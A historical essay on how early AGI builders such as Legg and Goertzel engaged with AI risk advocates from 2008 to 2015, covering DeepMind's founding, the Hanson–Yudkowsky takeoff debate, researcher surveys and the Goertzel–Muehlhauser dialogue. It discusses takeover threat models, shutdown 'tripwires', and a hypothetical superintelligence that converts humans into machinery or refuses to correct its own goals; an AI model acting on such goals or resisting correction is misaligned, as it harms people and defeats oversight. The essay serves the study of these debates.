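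### How DeepMind got started

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. According to TIME, they planned to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg became chief scientist.

DeepMind's founders needed investors when few would back an AGI company. A *Book Review* on the site Millicosm recounts how they found one, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who had given up his own plan to start coding an AGI eight years earlier, introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who also gave money to the institute. Thiel then gave DeepMind its first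 investment.

Thiel's reasons suggest that the introduction mattered. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have. By late 2012 he had stopped, because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Legg recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of neural network research, thought his forecast was "pretty crazy". Investors who consulted such experts would probably have stayed away, while people at the Summit already took AGI seriously.

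Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also became an early investor. Unlike Thiel, he was a risk advocate in his own right.

Legg spoke openly about the danger with people he might hire. He told TIME that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what it might do, to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject bonkers. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. The talks may have done more to screen out people who dismissed AGI than to discourage people who feared it.

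### What AI developers knew in 2011

Legg understood the risk argument better than most builders did. On May 10, 2011, Tallinn spoke by phone about the Singularity Institute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn said that, judging by his conversations with AI developers, they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, edited transcript). He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

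He mentioned one developer who did know the argument, Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This secondhand report shows that Yudkowsky had at least one respectful reader at Google, but not that Looks had changed his mind or went on to change how he worked.

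Tallinn put the chance that people would die in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, when a patient tries whatever might help. He wanted researchers to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He also wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not, and knew of only two to five, depending on how one counted.

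Karnofsky doubted that the institute's research would help even a careful builder. In the emails that followed the call, he described an AGI that worked like Google Maps. Given a goal, it would predict the results of possible actions and recommend the best one, but never act by itself. He thought such a machine would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people, and dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, who would ignore research on friendliness.

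Tallinn replied that someone could turn this adviser into an agent by adding a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. He thought competition would push developers to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for humans. He therefore thought it important that whoever built such a system understand the dangers, and he believed the institute's work made that more likely. This reasoning also supports putting safety-conscious people inside an AGI company.

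Karnofsky remained unconvinced because he thought a machine could be very powerful without rewriting itself. But Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and Karnofsky wrote that they were learning more about each other's views by email than they had by phone.

Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. Funding a careful AGI company could, at worst, bring about the danger it was meant to prevent.

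### Could risk advocates persuade builders?

Yudkowsky had tried for years to persuade builders one at a time. When he told them how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He wrote in 2008 that he had stopped trying after meeting a would-be AGI creator with a funded project who turned out to be a creationist.

Luke Muehlhauser had been more hopeful in his 2012 dialogue with Hibbard. He thought only a few people were doing the most promising AGI work. If so, risk advocates needed to convince only those few, and Legg would have been an obvious one. But Legg already believed in the danger, so they would have had to persuade him to wait.

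On October 27, 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the strategy of their institute, by then named MIRI, with Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. MIRI (2014) published the conversation the following January. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he had never expected much from the idea of going to "a random AGI project" decades later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it some safety results. He thought the builders would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern for safety than he saw in any AI project at the time.

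His reason was technical. He was willing to use parts of an ordinary AI system in a friendly one, including a vision system that had learned from data, but he did not know how to make a whole AI friendly if someone had already built it without thinking about its goals. He planned for MIRI to gather people who would do the research themselves, and he did not expect them to influence other projects.

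Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale. The more technical safety research people do in advance, the later a builder can add the results. If a builder has to include safety from the start, less research may be enough, but someone has to reach that builder early. Yudkowsky's view therefore made early persuasion more important, unless MIRI or a group that shared its concern built the first AGI.

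Muehlhauser had also moved away from outreach and strategy, deciding in early 2013 that MIRI should concentrate on technical research. He said that nobody else was likely to do this research, that it attracted stronger thinkers and more attention from academics, and that only people trying to design a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions. He did not say that attempts to persuade builders had failed. Other organizations had taken over much of the strategic and community work.

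DeepMind was a partial test of Yudkowsky's condition. One of its founders had worried about the danger from the start, but that didn't guarantee a design that made safety part of every component. In 2023 Legg told TIME that the methods his company was using to control the behavior of Gemini, its largest model, were nothing special. He thought that "more interesting" techniques might become necessary one or two generations later.

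### The sale to Google and its conditions

According to the LessWrong *Book review*, financial difficulties led to DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, and Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. He seems to have accepted less control in return for more time to do science.

The founders asked for conditions. *Book Review*, on the site AI Book Review, reports that DeepMind kept a degree of independence and its headquarters in London. *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article about a DeepMind ethicist on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), adds that the original terms prohibited military use of DeepMind's technology.

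According to news reports in January 2014, Google had also agreed to create an ethics board. Google never published a list of its members. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and then lapsed. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

The original condition banning military use lasted longer but also failed. According to 虎嗅网, Google has since agreed that the US military may use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The same article reports that Hassabis admits the fierce commercial competition is not what he planned, and that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully.

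The conditions gave DeepMind's founders some influence for a time, but Google owned the company and could wait until they had less bargaining power. Some LessWrong readers had worried about this right away. *Google may be trying to take over the world* asked whether anyone had "had a polite word" with Google about not killing all humans by accident. Google had just bought DeepMind, whose chief scientist, Shane Legg, could explain that danger as well as almost anyone.

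### A more careful laboratory or a faster race?

Legg strongly believed in the danger, but there is little evidence that debate persuaded him of it. The clearest change in his stated beliefs was giving up his general proof against Friendly AI. From at least 2008, he planned to build AGI carefully and learn about safety from real designs, and he kept to that plan despite direct criticism from Yudkowsky and Nesov. Acting on it also sped up the work that the risk advocates wanted to slow down.

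The debate may have made DeepMind more careful. In 2009 Legg warned that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The term was Yudkowsky's, which suggests that the risk advocates had at least shaped how Legg described the problem. He went on to lead DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. In 2023 he told TIME that later research had dealt with many of the difficulties early writers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to update their views. He still treats AGI as a public concern, and in an essay for the DeepMind Institute he, Hassabis and James Manyika call for urgent work across many disciplines to understand what AGI will mean for humanity.

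The debate also helped to create DeepMind, which found an investor through the institute's conference and Yudkowsky's introduction when few others wanted to fund AGI. DeepMind's success drew in larger competitors, and Musk's alarm about the company later contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Legg had partly foreseen this in 2011, when he called wider awareness of the risk a "double edged sword". He feared that large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

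The evidence that the debate helped to start DeepMind is more specific, because it includes a particular introduction and the investment that followed. It is harder to know how much difference this made. Legg and Hassabis might have found other money within a year or two, since by late 2012 Thiel already thought the field too mainstream. If another company would have taken DeepMind's place, the difference depends on how careful that company would have been compared with DeepMind. Legg made nearly the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, when he wrote that the safety of the first powerful AGI was probably what mattered.

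## Debate votes, surveys and interview series, 2008–2013

Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hibbard and Legg left enough writing to trace their views over several years, but four people are too few to show how common those views were. Between 2008 and 2013, a few people tried to record opinion more systematically by counting votes at a debate, handing out questionnaires at conferences and emailing researchers a standard list of questions.

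### One fast project or shared growth?

Robin Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked as an AI researcher. He was not trying to build an AGI, so his long argument with Yudkowsky is not evidence of whether a risk advocate could persuade a builder. But Hanson, like many builders, doubted that an AI would rapidly improve itself. He and Yudkowsky argued about this, and an audience voted on the question.

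*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to make tools that help it make better tools. It would keep the best ones to itself until it could take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

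Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

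Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the work. Suppose a tool makes editing text 50% more efficient, but editing is only 5% of the effort of inventing the next tool. The team then gains 2.5%. If editing were half of the effort, the team would gain 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. In a simplified version of this argument, each gain makes possible another gain k times as large:

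total gain = first gain × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If k is 0.2, a first gain of 50% leads to further gains of 10%, 2% and so on, and the total never passes 62.5%. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compared the second case to a nuclear pile going critical. He thought an AI could reach a k of 1 or more by redesigning its own thinking, because thinking is most of the work of inventing things.

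Hanson replied that economies already contain many loops of this kind, and that none had let one group take over the world. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, whose inventions can support a larger population. He counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals, but neighbors often copied the early farmers, and the gains from industry spread more widely still.

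Hanson and Yudkowsky also criticized each other's methods. Hanson wanted to use concepts economists had tested on many cases of growth, and he distrusted those Yudkowsky had invented for a single unprecedented event. Yudkowsky objected that the economists' models assumed researchers had human brains, so they could not show what would happen once researchers ran on faster and better hardware. He thought arguments from past cases turned into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its favorite comparison and refuses to give it up. Hanson answered in 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy, only that past jumps in growth gave a weak but useful starting point.

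Both criticisms have some force. Hanson was generalizing from only three events, and he had to judge that they were the relevant ones. Yudkowsky's approach avoided that problem but gave him few ways to discover he was wrong. When Hanson asked him to test his ideas against the historical record, Yudkowsky replied that he was making only rough predictions and needed less evidence for them.

### The vote at Jane Street, June 2011

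Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it.

By then Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their disagreement. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about the speed of takeoff, but Hanson accepted that the world as a whole might grow very fast and doubted that one small project would capture the growth. He thought this depended on whether minds owe their power mostly to their design or to how much they know. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights into the design of intelligence, and pointed out that humans dominate chimpanzees even though their brains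 have almost the same areas. Hanson replied that humans had won by accumulating culture. He compared a mind to New York, where a better street plan would matter much less than the millions of people already living and working there.

The moderator counted 45 votes for the motion and 40 against before the debate, and 32 for and 33 against afterward. Hanson reported the same figures on his blog and put "won" in quotation marks. He thought the result was probably weak evidence about him, because people who argue for unusual positions usually win such debates. He had won this way earlier against the economist Bryan Caplan, when the vote moved from 42–10 against him to 25–20.

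The number of people taking a side fell from 85 to 65, and the moderator said that many more were undecided. The swing toward Hanson was much smaller, with Yudkowsky's share of the votes cast falling from 53% to 49%. The totals are consistent with 13 Yudkowsky supporters and 7 Hanson supporters becoming unsure and nobody else moving. They are also consistent with another ten people on each side switching sides, because those switches would cancel out.

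A vote like this can show that an audience's views changed during an evening, but not which argument changed them or whether people still held the new view a month later. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific". In the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter suspected that Hanson had an advantage because his microphone made him louder. Another doubted that 90 minutes was enough, because reading the blog debate had taken them at least 20 hours. Still, Hanson told the audience, "You should be undecided," and becoming undecided may have been a reasonable response.

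Neither debater moved on the main point. Yudkowsky called this embarrassing, because a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that two rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. In June 2012 he wrote that he had never been able to persuade Hanson to give up his comparison with farming and industry, and Hanson restated his case the following February. They had agreed on smaller points. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that help one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky accepted them all and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely, but he said at Jane Street that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on it.

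### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

According to a commenter in the same LessWrong thread, in the debate Hanson cited an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) paper against alarmism. The AAAI is the field's main professional society. Its president at the time, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, had set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

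In an interim report that August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, wrote that the panelists were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control over machines. But the panelists wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Like Hanson, they could support safety research without accepting the risk advocates' forecast.

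The panel's leading AI researchers considered the advocates' argument without the advocates present. The members came from universities and large companies, and neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel was among them. They were skeptical after discussing the subject with one another, but that does not show how they would have responded to an advocate who could answer their objections.

### Asking the builders, 2009–2011

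In March 2009, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the AGI conference near Washington, DC. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most expected human-level AI within the next few decades. According to the *AGI-09 Survey* summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A machine passes this test if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation.

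The respondents disagreed much more about the danger. Baum and the Goertzels asked how likely the first machine to pass the test was to harm humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), a magazine article about the results, reports that four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Most of the others thought the chance depended on who built the machine. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it, which had been Hibbard's main fear.

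The respondents were 21 volunteers at a conference for people who thought AGI was worth working on, and one of the surveyors was a prominent AGI builder. The magazine article also overstates its support from an earlier poll, which Goertzel and colleagues present as broadly agreeing with theirs. That poll asked researchers a similar question at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. 41% said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

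Two years later Goertzel and James Barrat, a writer and filmmaker, emailed a shorter survey to people who had attended AGI-11. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 registered participants replied, and that about 85% thought AGI would be a net benefit to humankind. Respondents could answer only true or false, so someone who gave AGI a 60% chance of being wonderful and a 40% chance of killing everyone could reasonably have answered "true". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how worried the builders were.

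*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an Oxford poll from January 2011, which collected 35 answers at a conference on machine intelligence. Respondents could divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the most weight to the two extremes. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both, so the result did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists. Respondents' professional backgrounds made no clear difference, though with so few answers only a large difference would have shown up.

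### Kruel's emails to researchers

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote as XiXiDu, approached researchers individually. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews from 2011 to 2013 and reproduces Kruel's email. He told researchers that he wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its possible risks, that he was not a journalist, and that he would publish their answers on a community blog. In the latest version he asked six questions:

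1. By what year would AI have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming?
2. How much harder would it be to go from there to a substantially better AI?
3. Would AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research?
4. How likely was a human-level AI to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years?
5. How important was it to study the risks before building an AI that could radically modify itself?
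6. If people built such an AI without proof that it was safe, how likely was it to cause human extinction within 100 years?

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Twenty gave full answers about dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most seem to have thought human extinction implausible, but their answers varied widely. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, gave it a probability of zero and called the idea ludicrous. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said 0.001, Peter Gacs said near 1%, and Legg gave a range of 5% to 50%. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Pei Wang did not think it made sense to talk about a probability.

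There is no reliable count of how many interviewees already knew the risk argument, because Kruel's final list did not include that question. Among those who did know it, Legg was alarmed, while Wang and Loosemore were not persuaded. William Uther, another AI researcher, described much of the argument himself. A comment thread on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* quotes him as expecting problems that were "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", a story in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared, but Uther found it less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. So understanding how a machine could do harm by following instructions did not always lead to concern, though we cannot tell from the interviews whether it usually did.

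Several LessWrong readers worried that the questions were doing harm. A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2* thought they seemed loaded and might make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later. This is plausible, since question 6 asks researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction without explaining how it might happen. Researchers who imagined a robot rebellion were answering a different question from the one Kruel meant. The interviews could also reassure people. Kruel questioned the AGI researcher Kristinn Thórisson together with John Laird, and Thórisson's Icelandic institute, IIIM, announced in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* that their interview had helped to dispel some concerns and misconceptions.

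### The Oxford meeting, December 2012

Builders and risk advocates met in much larger numbers at St Anne's College, Oxford, in December 2012. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute hosted both AGI-12, the builders' annual conference, and a new conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organized the sessions on risk with Bostrom, writes in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that the AGI community had initiated the connection and that the vast majority of its participants also attended those sessions.

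The papers came from both sides, and some builders were working on the advocates' problems. Goertzel described an AGI design that might keep its original benevolent goals as it became more intelligent. In 2002, he and Yudkowsky had failed to settle whether an AGI could do this. Alexey Potapov, another builder, and a colleague proposed that a machine like AIXI should learn values from more mature minds instead of maximizing a reward. Hibbard's prize-winning paper there took the same broad approach. András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine would necessarily come to understand what is moral. His argument partly revived the hope Yudkowsky had held in 1998, and Bostrom's objection to that hope still applied.

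Müller warned that when researchers speculate about machines they know so little about, they risk producing something closer to theology than science. He also doubted the common assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals.

The builders invited the risk researchers, which showed that they were willing to give time at their own conference to the case against building AGI quickly. By Wang's account, though, safety was not a new subject for them. The meeting also led to the best survey of the period.

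### Were the builders less worried than other researchers?

About ten days after the Oxford meeting, Müller and Bostrom sent its participants a questionnaire. They sent the same one to attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

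| | AGI conferences | Philosophy and theory of AI | Greek association | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 of 111 | 43 of 88 | 26 of about 250 | 29 of 100 |
| Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2040 | 2048 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Median chance of far superhuman AI within 2 years of that | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance within 30 years | 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
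| Average chance of an extremely good outcome | 28% | 17% | 31% | 20% |
| Average chance of an outcome bad on balance | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 24% | 18% | 6% | 8% |

The people at the AGI conferences thought an existential catastrophe was three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. They expected human-level AI only about ten years earlier but were much more confident that superhuman AI would follow. Like the respondents in the 2011 Oxford poll, many of them apparently thought that AGI could be either wonderful or disastrous. These answers do not support the idea that people built AGI because they had never considered the danger.

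The survey cannot show whether the sessions on risk caused this difference, because it measured opinions only once. To measure change, Müller and Bostrom would have needed to ask the same people the same questions before the sessions. The participants may already have been worried when they arrived, and those who found the subject important may have been more likely to reply. The group also included some risk researchers, and everyone in it knew that the questionnaire came from the hosts. The philosophers and theorists, surveyed more than a year after a different conference, gave bad outcomes almost the same total probability, 35% against 36%. The outcome figures are also averages, so a few very pessimistic people could have raised them considerably.

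Comparing surveys from different years does not show whether anyone changed their mind. At the 2009 AGI conference, the median date for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test was 2040. The median was also 2040 at the 2012 conference, but for a machine that could do most jobs, and a machine could pass the Turing test without being able to do that. Different people answered the two surveys, and those in 2009 did not answer anonymously.

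Another difficulty is that most people did not answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused because he thought it was biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, but only three then answered. Their answers gave no sign that those who had not replied expected AI later than those who had, though three people are too few to settle the matter. Stuart Russell did respond, and in a signed comment recorded in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, he wrote that the field needed to take itself seriously and that it was "time to grow up".

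Concern among AI researchers was also much older than the Singularity Institute. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

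## Goertzel's case against the Singularity Institute, 2010–2015

Ben Goertzel knew the risk argument thoroughly and still went on building AGI. Between 2010 and 2015 he explained his reasons at length, which surveys of how worried builders were can't show. He had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, and he was still one of its advisers when he wrote the best-known criticism of it by a builder.

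Goertzel's job had been smaller than its title suggests, because he never directed any research at the institute other than OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In an essay republished by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, he recalls that the institute and his company Novamente jointly paid to start OpenCog in 2008. He took the title while the institute was helping to fund the project. Yudkowsky had decided six years before this funding that he was not ready to write AGI code. The institute's interest in OpenCog declined after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as its head, and Goertzel later gave up the title. He left on good terms. He praised the institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it to its Singularity Summits, and he sat with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, another futurist organization.

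### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on October 29, 2010, after a post about his AI project, OpenCog, drew many hostile comments. People influenced by the institute told him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust. Other readers asked him to explain his position, and he wrote the essay in response.

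He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that pursuing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity and that its ethics were a very important problem. He objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and had never found a clear argument for the claim in one place. He therefore put one together from four premises:

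1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably develop into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

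Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if the premises were true. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, but thought a very intelligent mind might come to feel connected to the universe and be reluctant to crush other beings, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. He doubted the second premise because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that point to be gradual. He had no strong view about the fourth premise and thought the answer would depend on features of the machine that researchers could identify only by experimenting with simpler ones.

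These replies make the conclusion uncertain, but they do not make it improbable. Let h be the chance of a hard takeoff, and d the chance that it ends in disaster if nobody has proved the design safe:

chance of disaster = h × d

For the chance of disaster to reach 90%, h and d would each have to be about 95%, and Goertzel was right that nobody had shown they were that high. But someone who has no idea about either number and puts both at 50% still gets a 25% chance of extinction, which most people would find alarming.

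Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. It also needs an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any mind with high general intelligence and limited computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself. He thought it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

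These doubts do not weaken the Scary Idea. If an unproved design would probably kill everyone, and no proof is possible, nobody should build an AGI. The doubts are a reason to go ahead only for someone who already believes a proof is unnecessary.

Goertzel's plan was much the same as in 2004. Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, lab assistants and robot butlers, and study their ethics. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff, although he admitted that such people might hastily build a superhuman machine that did harm of its own accord. He also thought people would die because of delay, since AGI could help cure diseases. He answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that avoiding beneficial AGI over speculative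 fears meant "killing my grandma".

### The replies on LessWrong

In the LessWrong thread on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a commenter objected that Goertzel had misread the premise about fragile values. In the commenter's view, the main worry was that programmers would underestimate the complexity of giving an AGI roughly human values, settle for "hacky" solutions, and never succeed, rather than that an AGI would start with such values and lose them.

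This criticism is fair. Human values vary a lot, but the variations have much in common that people rarely think to mention. Chicken soup recipes also vary, and most are fine, but one that leaves out cooking the chicken could make people ill. Goertzel described human values as nebulous and shifting, and thought people grasp them mostly through experience and empathy. He took this as a reason to teach an AGI instead of trying to formalize its goals, but it is also a reason to expect that early attempts will miss something.

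Another commenter developed Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring empathy, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would not wipe out humanity because it would lose the benefits of cooperating with people for a very long time. Someone else cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Vladimir Nesov, who had argued with Legg in 2008, answered that this principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, but a superintelligence could also convert them into something more useful. If trade with humans were worth 5 units to it and machinery made from the same matter were worth 50, it would do better to build the machinery.

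Commenters in the thread also compared AGI to ordinary software. Untested code nearly always has bugs, so a self-improving AGI would probably have some in the parts meant to stop it from killing people. A skeptic asked why the machine could not fix its own bugs, and others replied that it would not want to fix a mistake in its utility function. But programmers find most bugs by running the program, which is roughly what Goertzel wanted to do with his artificial toddlers. His plan therefore depends on whether tests on a weak machine reveal how a much stronger one will behave.

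Readers disagreed about whether the institute had ever written its argument down. One found Goertzel's complaint odd because his reconstruction of the argument matched what they had seen on LessWrong. Others posted links, including one to the 44-page chapter by Yudkowsky that had started the smiley-face quarrel. A critic who had read nearly all of them still wanted a single "well-structured top-down argument". By October 31, another reader had concluded that no such document existed and noticed that most of the institute's defenders had retreated to a weaker claim, that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. The next day, somebody posted a list on LessWrong headed "What I would like the SIAI to publish".

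### The dialogue with Muehlhauser, January–May 2012

Luke Muehlhauser had been running the institute for only a few months when he began a written debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) starts from six points of agreement, nearly the same ones that Hibbard later accepted.

Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. Muehlhauser relied on logic, probability theory, decision theory and research on human biases. Goertzel used probability theory in his own AGI work but did not think it was uniquely correct. One standard justification for it, Cox's axioms, assumes a reasoner who reaches the same estimate by every possible route, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could do. Muehlhauser replied that real minds can still approximate the ideal. Goertzel answered that no theorem shows that approximating it is the best use of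 limited resources. The disagreement was relevant to AGI safety because the institute often pictured an AGI as an approximation to an ideal agent that maximizes a utility function.

Goertzel also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real. This hurt his credibility with LessWrong readers. One became slightly less confident that AI would improve itself rapidly, because Goertzel believed that too. After others pointed out that a claim does not become less likely when an unreliable person believes it, the reader decided that their confidence should barely have changed.

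Goertzel and Muehlhauser argued longest about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt that this goal was "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser did not know what that meant. He thought the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would have no reason to give it up. Goertzel then roughly defined a stupid goal as one that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the world and could change its top-level goals in response.

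This definition does not answer Muehlhauser's question of why a machine would ever let its top-level goals change. Goertzel's better argument was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so a real AGI might run largely on unconscious processes, and its goals might drift even if it tried to keep them fixed. But goals that drift away from Mickey Mouse would not necessarily drift toward kindness, and in 2001 Goertzel himself had expected AIs to drift toward indifference.

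Goertzel made more progress with his old complaint about the missing argument. He recalled that in 2010 Anna Salamon, who worked with the institute, told his class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and raise it carefully. By his account, she fell back on saying that there was at least some risk and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he'd had much the same argument with five other people connected with the institute, including Yudkowsky.

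Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things: give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser wrote, "I have the same complaint." He said publicly that many people at the institute held the view but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write up arguments for "whatever I end up believing" once he had worked through them. He also agreed to reword a passage in his paper with Salamon because it seemed to imply that Goertzel was not working on safety. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

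Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not made its case properly, but he did not say the case was wrong. Goertzel wrote that if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would most probably be destructive, "I would stop doing the work and do something else with my time".

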